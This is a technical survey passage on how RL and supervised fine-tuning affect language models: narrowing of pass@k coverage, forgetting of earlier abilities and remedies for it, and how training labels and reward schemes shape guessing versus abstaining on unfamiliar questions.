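The Qwen2.5-Math models show how this can hurt performance outside the training set. They sometimes solve a problem by writing Python code and sometimes by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words worked better on the training problems, and by the end of RL the models had almost stopped using code. But on Minerva, one of the four tests, code had been more accurate before RL, so the change in method is a plausible reason why coverage on that test fell.

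### Training on problems the model tends to fail

The usual safeguards did not prevent the narrowing. One of them, clipping, limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Nguyen and colleagues found that clipping kept working on answers in the training batch, but that token probabilities in answers outside the batch changed by more than the limit more and more often.

Another safeguard is the KL penalty. Nguyen and colleagues left it out of their runs, so their case against it is theoretical. Suppose the base model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. If RL reduces one of them to 0.0001, the usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is about 0.69 before multiplying by $\beta$, and it barely increases even if that probability falls to zero. Swapping the two distributions gives a penalty of about 3.9, which grows without limit as the answer's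 probability approaches zero.

Their proposed remedy, SELF, uses the swapped version. It also takes the model's most likely answer to each problem, generated by choosing the most likely token at every step, and trains on the problem only if that answer is wrong. This stops easy problems from dominating the updates. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, SELF had these results on Minerva and on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems:

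| | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, many attempts | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.0% | 67.6% | 11.6% | 66.9% |
| GRPO | 14.1% | 58.6% | 29.4% | 60.7% |
| SELF | 14.6% | 72.0% | 30.4% | 71.7% |

With many attempts per problem, SELF solved more problems than GRPO in all 12 comparisons across three models and four tests, and more than the base model in 9. With one attempt, it did slightly worse than GRPO in 7 of the 12. SELF changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, so these comparisons don't show how much each change contributed. It also can't create a training signal for a problem that the model never solves.

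### Whether RL adds to what a model can solve

Researchers disagree about whether RL ever increases coverage. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with hundreds of attempts. According to Yang, they found that at most 1% of problems on two mathematics tests were solved by the RL model but not the base model in up to 1,024 attempts.

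Other results suggest that RL can also teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. Tu, Wu and colleagues review the evidence on both sides in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025). The best-known example is *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for unusually long. They used a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a fixed copy of itself, and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one. They reported solutions that sampling from the base model did not produce, with the largest gains where the base model did worst. In another study, He and colleagues gave extra reward to correct answers that the model was unlikely to produce, which improved its success at proving theorems over multiple attempts.

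Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, retested the ProRL models and several others. (Four of them had also worked on ProRL.) They sampled up to 8,192 answers to each mathematics question and up to 16,384 to some puzzles, and recorded which questions each model solved at least once:

| RL model | Both solved | Only RL model | Only starting model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
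| ProRL v2 (1.5B) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7B) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 (1B, mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

After RL, every model tested lost more questions than it gained. Some of the changes must be due to chance, because a model can miss a question that it solves very rarely, whether before or after RL. But if RL had changed nothing, gains and losses should have been about equal. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for ProRL's 175 losses and 48 gains, though it could explain Phi-4's 23 losses and 16 gains.

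Yang compared 20 released RL models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. All of them write long reasoning before they answer. Yang split each gain in pass@1 into three parts:

- *finishing*, which means answering before the token limit
- *reliability*, which means being right more often after finishing
- *reach*, which means solving problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the same count in reverse

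When answers were limited to about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change from reinforcement learning came from the model finishing more of its answers within the limit. When the starting model had enough tokens, most of the gain came from more reliably solving problems it could already solve. Solving problems that the starting model could not solve added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

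Eight attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that solves it 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing all eight. Yang therefore gave the starting models 56 more attempts at each of 121 physics problems that only the RL models had solved, and the starting models solved 87. Yang then examined the remaining 34 problems and 23 others, and judged that only 5 of all 144 showed a real advance in the model's ability at physics. Most of the others were problems the starting model could already solve, or where the two answers differed only in form.

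### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Whether a model trained with RL outperforms its base model can depend on how many attempts each gets. In a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% of questions with one attempt and its base model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 40% and ProRL solved 30%. On a hard graph-colouring task, the base model scored 12% with one attempt and ProRL scored 96%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Testing with only a few attempts would show a large advance in both cases. Tu and colleagues point out that some papers give the RL model more attempts than the base model, which can make additional search look like better reasoning. They also note that RL tends to make models abstain less, which affects comparisons on factual questions.

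AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model given 8,192 attempts could hit the right one by luck. Checking only the final answer would then overstate the base model's coverage. Tu and colleagues report that gains from RL are often larger when tests also require a valid chain of reasoning. This is probably the best objection to the claim that RL adds nothing, but it doesn't affect Yang's result in the same way, because Yang used far fewer attempts.

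The token limit also affects the measured reach. ProRL v2 was trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and its starting model often ran out before answering. Yang doesn't normally count the problems where this happened as ones the starting model can't solve. Counting them would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points at that limit. But with 64,000 tokens, the starting models of recipes like this one solved 44% of the problems of this kind that the RL models got right.

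Longer training has opposite effects in different studies. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On olympiad mathematics, its pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. At step 30 the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22, and by step 300 it had gained 5 and lost 61. On AIME 2025, coverage rose from 21 questions to 22 before falling to 20. ProRL reported that prolonged training widened coverage, but it also changed the penalty and the clipping, so the studies differ in more than length. Across the 16 models whose training length Yang could establish, length had almost no correlation with reach (0.13).

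One suggested reason for ProRL's success is that it kept the model's choices varied. Wu and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly. The average entropy of ProRL's token choices rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The model was reaching fewer different answers through more varied wording or routes. This can be an improvement when a question has one right answer, but it makes varied tokens weak evidence of wider coverage.

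The mix of tasks also affects the result. Of the questions the base model had failed, ProRL v2 solved 9 of 136 in mathematics (7%) and 39 of 705 elsewhere (6%), so by this measure there is no sign that RL helped more outside mathematics overall. Although 39 of the 48 new successes were outside mathematics, the base model had already solved 91% of the mathematics questions, which left little to gain there. Particular tasks can differ. An earlier version, ProRL v1, kept its lead over the base model up to the largest number of attempts on a few puzzle tasks, which fits the argument that RL adds more in areas that pretraining covered thinly.

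Qin and colleagues tested whether RL adds coverage, using an artificial task in which they controlled all the training data. RL added coverage when the model could try new actions and apply them to problems with a similar structure, but not under some other conditions. Standard RL may therefore add little coverage to language models because they rarely explore in this way, and a different training setup might do better.

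### Lost capacity or rarer answers

Most of the evidence suggests that solutions to the problems RL neglects remain in the weights and that the model samples them less often, although none of these studies measured what the weights store. If RL moved capacity from those problems to others, the solutions should disappear from the weights.

Changing the training algorithm can widen coverage without enlarging the model. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, which make many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, score each copy and move the weights towards the changes that scored well. Both methods used right-or-wrong rewards and about the same amount of computation. After training on grade-school mathematics, models trained with GRPO scored below the base model on both pass@16 and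 pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32.

Evolution strategies improved pass@1 by less than GRPO did, so they may have kept more coverage simply by changing the model less. SELF is harder to explain this way, since it almost matched GRPO with one attempt and did better with many. Wu and colleagues also compared DAPO with SFT on the same model and dataset, and on Minerva SFT left the model with wider coverage. DAPO was ahead with one attempt (41% to 36%), but with 256 attempts SFT reached 67%, while DAPO reached 55%, below the base model's 63%.

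Nguyen and colleagues found more negative interference in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the 1.5-billion-parameter one, although a shortage of capacity should ease as models grow. After GRPO, the larger model solved 58.6% of AIME 2025 when given many attempts, and the smaller one solved 64.1%. The 14-billion-parameter models that Wu and colleagues tested failed few of the questions they had solved before training, but they had different starting models and training recipes, so they don't isolate the effect of size.

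Wu and colleagues also measured how predictable good solutions were to ProRL on questions that the base model had solved but ProRL had not. They used *perplexity*, which is 1 if a model predicts every token of a text with certainty and rises as the text becomes less predictable. On AIME 2024, Claude Sonnet 4's solutions to these questions had a perplexity of 1.70 for the base model and 2.12 for ProRL. For questions that neither model solved, the base model's figure was 8.76. So ProRL was less likely than the base model to write the solutions to the questions it had lost, but they were still much more predictable to it than solutions to the unsolved questions were to the base model. The comparison covers only a few questions, and predicting each token of an existing solution is easier than producing a solution.

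The gains also look like changes in sampling. Yang used a language model to find the step that made an RL model's physics solution right where the starting model's was wrong. On problems that the starting model solved one to four times in eight, a step decided the result in 26 cases, and in all of them the starting model had written that step in another attempt. In a separate random sample, a human confirmed that ten steps were new to the RL model's solution, and nine of them also appeared in the starting model's other attempts. Qin and colleagues similarly found that GRPO mainly helped models carry out a plan correctly, and that even the smallest model usually had a valid plan before RL.

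Interference is competition between problems, and it can happen even when a network has spare capacity. If a solution is still in the weights but the model now rarely produces it, a prompt or a different training method might bring it back.

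## How training on a new task erases earlier abilities

Training can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task. A model fine-tuned on chemistry questions may get worse at writing code, even though none of the chemistry examples contradict what it had learned about code.

### Forgetting with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The old task has one example, in which the input (1, 1) should give the output 2. The weights (1, 1) solve it. The new task also has one example, in which the input (1, 0) should give the output 3.

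The loss on the new task is $\frac{1}{2}(w_1-3)^2$, so training raises $w_1$ from 1 to 3. It leaves $w_2$ at 1 because $x_2$ is zero in the new example. The final weights, (3, 1), solve the new task but give 4 for the old input. The error on the old input grows at every step, but the new loss has no term for that error, so training does nothing to reduce it.

The model had enough capacity for both tasks, since the weights (3, −1) solve both. But (3, 1) has the same loss on the new data, so training on the new data alone does not favor (3, −1). Replaying the old example alongside the new one would lead to (3, −1).

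If the old task had used only the second input, training on the new task would not have harmed performance on it. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) derive the same result for features in a toy network, where an old feature that is inactive in the new task gets no gradient. The damage is worst when the two tasks use the same feature as evidence for opposite answers. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights slightly at every training step, can weaken even the inactive features.

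Superposition makes such clean separation unlikely in a real network. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained a small network with replay on a sequence of artificial tasks and tracked how strongly it represented each feature. Weak features that overlapped heavily with others faded fastest, while strong features resisted fading even when they overlapped. Rarely active features overlapped more but also tended to be stronger, so rarity alone didn't determine what the network forgot.

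### SFT forgets more than RL

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They used either SFT or GRPO; the GRPO runs had right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, they took the SFT answers from stronger models and kept only the correct ones.

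Forgetting depends on settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), so the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. They tested the language models for forgetting on six tests unrelated to the new task, covering areas such as common sense, general knowledge and coding. With RL, these scores barely changed as the model learned the new task. With SFT they fell, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large drops in the other scores.

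In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle solved by writing an equation that reaches a target number. The answers used for SFT came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In the table, "gain" is the rise in accuracy on the trained task, and "drop" is the average fall on the other tasks, which also included mathematics and two safety tests. Both are in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

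| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

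SFT sometimes improved performance on the new task more than RL did, especially for instruction following, but it always caused more forgetting. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended conversation, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 was 41.6% before training. It fell to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after RL.

### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far a model's answers to the new task move from the original model's. They measure this as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, averaged over questions from the new task, where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the trained one. The usual RL penalty puts the two in the opposite order. If they are right, a developer could estimate forgetting without testing every old ability.

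To save compute, researchers tested the idea on a small network that had learned to classify clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. They then trained it only on the digits and checked how well it still classified clothing. For a picture of an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so the network could solve the task in many ways.

Suppose the original network, when shown a 4, gives each even label a probability of 0.16 and each odd label 0.04. RL rewards every even label, so ideally it raises all five to 0.198. SFT on data that labels every even digit "0" might instead give "0" a probability of 0.95 and each other even label 0.01. Both networks are then right 99% of the time. But if the odd labels share the remaining 1% equally, the KL divergence from the original is 0.43 after RL and 2.1 after SFT.

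Over many runs, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), and SFT and RL fell on the same curve. When the divergence was computed with the two models in reverse order, it explained 93%. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%, even when Shenfeld and colleagues weighted the changes by how much they mattered to the old task. In the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation.

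Two further experiments suggest that the answers a model learns affect forgetting more than the algorithm does. When the researchers chose SFT labels that were always correct and as close as possible to the original network's answers, SFT caused less forgetting than RL. When they used labels from an RL-trained network, SFT did about as well as RL.

RL stays close because it trains on the model's own answers. Suppose the original model is right with probability $P$. Discarding its wrong answers and scaling up the rest gives a distribution $q$ that is always correct, with

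$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = -\ln P$$

No other always-correct distribution has a smaller divergence. In the digit example, the smallest divergence is $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$, while always answering "0" gives $-\ln 0.16 \approx 1.83$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL converges to the closest solution, but their proof relies on assumptions that neural networks generally don't meet.

### The importance of fresh on-policy data

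Unlike SFT, RL can also learn from wrong answers. To test whether this affects forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry task. A version of RL that learned only from correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO. A method that used both correct and incorrect answers from other models forgot about as much as SFT. Where the answers come from therefore seems to matter more than whether training penalises wrong ones.

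Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by removing parts of GRPO. Leaving out its KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler algorithm, which lacks GRPO's comparison within groups, learned less but still forgot far less than models trained with SFT.

They also tried SFT on correct answers written by the original model. After this SFT on general knowledge, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 after GRPO. By the argument above, the SFT should have caused little forgetting, because these answers come from the distribution closest to the original model's among those that are always correct.

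A plausible explanation is that SFT on a fixed set of texts keeps making those texts more likely even after the model matches the distribution they came from. Consistent with this, the divergence from the original model was 39.3 after this kind of SFT and 4.1 after GRPO. When Chen and colleagues had the Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT reached about the same accuracy as before on the new task, with little or no forgetting. Answers from a slightly outdated version of the model can therefore be enough to limit forgetting, and this takes less computation than generating answers at every step.

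### Where the KL account falls short

Across the methods and tasks for which Chen and colleagues report KL divergence, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52, so it accounts for 27% of the variation. When the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on general knowledge, SFT on its own answers produced a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points, while SFT on the larger model's answers produced a larger divergence of 9.2 but a smaller drop of 11.9 points. GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 34.9 but a drop of only 0.9 points. Comparisons between tasks are rough because longer answers can have a larger divergence, but they suggest that no single level of KL divergence is safe.

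In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions. To find the heads it used for chemistry questions, they replaced the heads' activations with those from an altered question, such as one about a different molecule, and checked which replacements changed the answer. They found 297 such heads in the original model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) preserved about 52% of them and reinforcement learning (RL) about 68%. The RL model also retained more of its other abilities, even though its KL divergence from the original was larger than the SFT model's.

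This result doesn't refute Shenfeld and colleagues' finding, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured the divergence on tests of old abilities, not on the new task. They also started RL from the SFT model, so their results don't compare RL alone with SFT alone. The heads they tracked were used for chemistry, so the experiment doesn't show that losing them caused the failures on other tasks.

Another possibility is that SFT teaches a style along with the right answer. A teacher might always write "four" where "4" would be equally correct. SFT trains the model to prefer "four", while RL that rewards correctness favours neither form. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could make a model get an old task wrong, even if every new example is correct.

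Their model chooses between two meanings, 0 and 1, each of which it can express in several ways. It chooses meaning 1 if

$$\Delta\alpha \cdot x + \max_{a \in A_1} \beta_a \cdot x - \max_{a \in A_0} \beta_a \cdot x > 0$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\Delta\alpha$ measures the preference for meaning 1 over meaning 0, $\beta_a$ measures the preference for expression $a$ over others with the same meaning, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the two sets of expressions. Suppose the first term is 0.5, which correctly favours meaning 1. If SFT has raised the preference for one expression of meaning 0 so much that the style terms sum to −0.7, the total is −0.2 and the model gives the wrong answer.

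Liang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, SFT on a second task causes errors on a first task that the model had solved perfectly, while RL causes none. One condition is that the teacher's style preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other. The proof averages over all possible prompts. In simulations with a limited number of prompts, RL also caused forgetting, but less than SFT at every learning rate. In this model, the errors from SFT disappear if it continues long enough in small steps.

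Liang and colleagues didn't test a language model. Style also can't be the full explanation, because the Llama model that trained on its own answers had no outside style to copy and still forgot a lot. But their argument shows why the same KL divergence could do different amounts of damage, since only some changes in wording affect old answers.

### Why RL can protect other tasks but lose coverage on its own

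RL seems to preserve a model's abilities here, but it reduced coverage in several studies of RL on mathematics. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on other tasks, while the coverage studies measured whether a model could solve problems similar to its training problems at least once in hundreds or thousands of attempts.

A small change in a model's answers can greatly reduce coverage. Suppose a model solves a problem 2% of the time before RL and 0.1% of the time afterwards. Treating each answer as simply right or wrong, the KL divergence is

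$$0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.001} + 0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.999} \approx 0.04$$

Pass@1 falls by only 1.9 percentage points, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 23%. So a model can stay very close to the original and still lose most of its coverage of such problems. Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues didn't report pass@k on unrelated tasks, so RL may reduce coverage on those tasks too.

RL stays closer to the original model than SFT on another model's answers does, but not as close as possible. The proof that RL finds the closest solution assumes that each update fits the rescaled distribution almost exactly, and an ordinary gradient step doesn't. The proof is therefore compatible with the winner-take-all effect, even though the closest solution would keep all correct answers in their original proportions. The digit experiment is consistent with this, since SFT on the closest labels forgot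 less than RL.

Chen and colleagues illustrated the difference by representing a model's answers as bell curves and training them towards a new target. When one curve had to cover both old and new answers, the RL-like method lost more of the old ones than the SFT-like method (0.70 against 0.64, where 1 would be a complete loss). When old and new answers had separate curves, the RL-like method moved the new curve and left the old one largely intact, while the SFT-like method lost 0.12 on the same scale. If different tasks are like separate curves, and solutions to one problem share a curve, RL could preserve performance on other tasks while narrowing the range of solutions to the task being trained. However, the RL-like method also began to lose old answers when the new target was far from anything the model already produced.

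### Remedies and their costs

On-policy training limits forgetting by keeping the model's new answers close to its old ones, but the model has to generate answers throughout training. Facts that it never produces have to come from outside data, and its earlier abilities then have to be protected in some other way.

**Replay.** Replay adds the missing term for old data to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

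The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training protects the old behaviour. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of $L_{\text{replay}}$. One trains the model to predict the next token of old text, as in pretraining. The other penalises the KL divergence between the model's predictions on that text and those of a frozen copy.

If the original pretraining data isn't available, a language model can generate a substitute. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that begins a text, it produced text resembling its pretraining data, including the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. They then trained it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Training on Verilog alone reduced its scores on three science and general-knowledge tests. Adding the KL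 penalty on the self-generated text almost eliminated the drop.

Text from Olmo 3's training data worked equally well with the KL penalty, but training on it with next-token prediction caused more forgetting than using no replay. This is probably because next-token prediction taught the model another new distribution, whereas the KL penalty only trains it to keep its existing predictions.

By default, Marek and colleagues used one replay sequence for every four new ones. Replay therefore adds a moderate amount of training compute, although the method also requires generating the text and, for the KL version, running the frozen copy.

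Replay works only if the model has room for both old and new knowledge. Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million parameters and then taught them Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter couldn't. For that model, changing $\lambda$ only changed how much English it lost for each improvement in Spanish.

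This is direct evidence that limited capacity can cause forgetting, though it didn't involve reward. Limited capacity could also affect released models, since developers have trained some small ones on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. But a larger model doesn't solve the problem on its own. Shenfeld and colleagues found about the same trade-off for SFT in Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Marek and colleagues found that increasing model size helped, but less than replay did.

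Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting in Marek's experiments but made training slower. Below a certain point, halving the rate doubled the number of training steps without any further benefit. Chen and colleagues found that a learning rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but their model never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data. With replay, Marek could train models at a high learning rate and finish sooner, with little forgetting.

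**Penalties on important weights.** Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and penalises changes to the important ones. It needs no old data while training on the new task, but it requires computing an importance estimate for every weight beforehand and storing it.

The method treats each weight separately, which can be a problem when weights work together. In the two-weight example, both weights are equally important to the old task. With a penalty as strong as the new loss, training ends at (2, 1), which gives 2 instead of 3 on the new task and 3 instead of 2 on the old one. It doesn't reach (3, −1), which would solve both tasks, because the penalty also discourages the necessary change in $w_2$. Shenfeld and colleagues found a weak link between forgetting and changes in important weights,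 which is another reason to doubt the method, but they didn't test the penalty itself.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the addition might be the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, so it needs much less memory. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly but also removes the new ability.

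A model trained with LoRA can still forget earlier abilities. When Marek and colleagues taught mathematics to a 205-million-parameter model, LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. They used the same low learning rate for every method, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage because it usually needs a higher one. Even so, the result shows that training fewer parameters doesn't guarantee less forgetting.

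Of these remedies, replay with a KL penalty has the best evidence when the new knowledge has to come from outside the model. However, most of Marek's experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters and a single new task, so the results may not carry over to a large model that trains repeatedly on user feedback.

### Whether forgotten abilities can be recovered

A model can fail a test it used to pass because it has lost the ability or because it can no longer use it. Masip and colleagues make this distinction for individual features. If a feature fades or starts to overlap with others, later layers can't recover the lost information. If it stays distinct but points in a new direction, later layers may process it incorrectly, and adjusting those layers is enough to restore the ability.

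Some losses do seem recoverable. Chen and colleagues cite Kotha and colleagues (2024), who argue that a fine-tuned model can respond to an old task as if it were the new one, and that a carefully chosen prompt can bring the old ability back. They also cite two other 2024 studies which suggest that a little retraining can revive lost behaviour. Palit and colleagues observed old facts partially returning without further training on them, which is also hard to explain if the facts were gone.

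The zero win rate after SFT on Countdown may be a similar case. The model may have started to respond to every request as if it were a puzzle, since two passes through 10,000 number puzzles are unlikely to have erased everything it needed for conversation. However, Chen and colleagues didn't try to restore its earlier behaviour.

Other evidence suggests that SFT changes more than the form of the answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models internally represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. They used a scale where 1 means that the same paragraphs remain close together. RL scored 0.94 and SFT scored 0.56, although both had learned the new task about equally well. This shows that SFT reorganised the representations, but it doesn't establish that SFT erased what they contained.

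Retraining a model on some of the facts it has forgotten, then testing it on the rest, can help show whether those facts were erased or are still stored. Suppose a model has forgotten 1,000 facts and researchers retrain it on 100 of them. If it recovers only those 100, it may have learned them again. If it also recovers many of the other 900, and the same retraining doesn't produce a similar improvement in a model that never learned them, the first model must have kept them in some form.

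## What a model answers when the question is unfamiliar

A language model asked for Kalai's birthday can be very likely to answer with a date even if it hasn't stored the right one. Suppose it gives 95% of its probability to dates, spread evenly over the year, and 5% to "I don't know". Each date then has a probability below 0.3%, but 95% of the model's sampled answers will be dates, and a wrong date reads as fluently as the right one.

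A model that lacks a fact is likely to answer "I don't know" only if it has been trained to. Fine-tuning often makes that answer less likely, because human annotators or other models usually write the training answers, which can contain facts that the model being trained doesn't have.

### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed an account of what the model learns from such examples. When a training question is familiar, the pretrained model already associates it with the answer, and fine-tuning only has to bring that answer out. When the question is unfamiliar, there is no association to build on. The model can still reduce its loss by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions look like as a group. The best it can do without using the question at all is

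$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} L\big(P(y), s_i\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $x_i$ is a question, $s_i$ is its training signal (a target answer in SFT, a reward function in RL) and $L$ is the loss. The distribution $P(y)$ is the same for every question. Kang and colleagues call it an intelligent "blind guess" and predict that the model will fall back on it whenever a later question is unfamiliar.

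For SFT, the blind guess is the distribution of answers among the unfamiliar examples. Suppose the questions are multiple choice with options A to D, and half of the unfamiliar ones are labeled B and half C. A model that can't tell them apart has a loss of 2 bits per question if it gives each letter a probability of 25%. Its loss falls to 1 bit if it gives B and C 50% each, and no other fixed distribution has a lower loss.

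Neural networks without pretraining behave similarly. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) found that a network's predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move further from the training data. This constant is close to the single prediction that, if given for every input, would minimise the average loss over all the training data. The newer hypothesis is that in a fine-tuned language model the constant reflects only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, which may be few enough for a developer to relabel.

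### Changing the guess by changing the labels

Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. They ranked questions by how badly the pretrained model did on them with a few examples in its prompt. They then fine-tuned copies of the model, varying only the training signal for unfamiliar questions.

The first test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. One model was trained on data in which the correct letters were spread evenly over A to D. The other was trained on data in which they were spread evenly for familiar questions, but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones. Both models tended to choose the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards 25% for each letter, and the second's towards 50% B and 50% C.

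The second test used TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. One model, trained on the correct answer to every question, gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. Another was trained on "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions and the correct answers for the rest. It mostly answered familiar questions correctly, and answered "I don't know" more often as the questions became less familiar.

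That result alone could mean the model had just learned to say "I don't know" more often. A third model, the control, was trained on the same number of "I don't know" labels, but they weren't tied to unfamiliar questions. Its mix of answers and abstentions stayed about the same however familiar the question was. So the second model had learned *when* to abstain, and it could only do so because its labels depended on what it knew.

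However, the guess can be more confident than the formula implies. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 44 million parameters from scratch on biographies of invented people. The model first learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall, which gives the best guess about an unknown person, and stayed at that level for some time. When it began to learn facts about individuals, its confidence about people it had never seen rose above what the overall frequencies justified, though it was still lower than for people in the training data. One plausible reason is that an unseen name partly activates what the model has stored about similar names.

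This happened in pretraining on a narrow synthetic dataset, so it doesn't contradict the results on Llama 2. It suggests that a confident answer is weak evidence that the model has learned the fact. Kang and colleagues also say that their account applies to entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar.

### How rewards set the guess in RL

In RL, the blind guess is whatever earns the highest average reward over the unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues trained models with two reward schemes, both of which allowed abstention:

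| | Correct | Wrong | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme 1 | +2 | −3 | −3 |
| Scheme 2 | +2 | −3 | 0 |

If the model's answer is right with probability $p$, answering earns an average of

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

Under scheme 2, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if $5p - 3 > 0$, which requires confidence above 60%. An answer with a 50% chance of being right loses half a point on average. Under scheme 1, the condition is $5p - 3 > -3$, so guessing scores better on average whenever $p$ is above zero, even for a birthday with one chance in 365 of being right.

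A random guess on a four-option question earns −1.75 on average, which is better than the −3 for abstaining under scheme 1 but worse than the 0 for abstaining under scheme 2. As questions became less familiar, the model trained under scheme 1 guessed randomly more often, and the one trained under scheme 2 abstained more often. The same happened on TriviaQA. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else has the same effect as scheme 1, because it also scores abstention no better than an error.

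The 60% threshold applies to each question separately, but the blind guess is one policy for all unfamiliar questions. To apply the threshold, a model needs some internal sign of how likely it is to answer a particular question correctly. The experiment shows that Llama 2 had a sign good enough to distinguish familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, but not that it switched at exactly 60%.

### Reward models also guess

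A program can check a multiple-choice answer but not a biography, so developers often use a second model, called a *reward model*, to score long answers. The reward model can lack facts too. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct, and found that they rated unfamiliar answers the way the unfamiliar examples in their training data had been rated. When those examples were all correct answers, the model rated unfamiliar answers highly, including false ones. When they were all incorrect, it rated even true answers as false.

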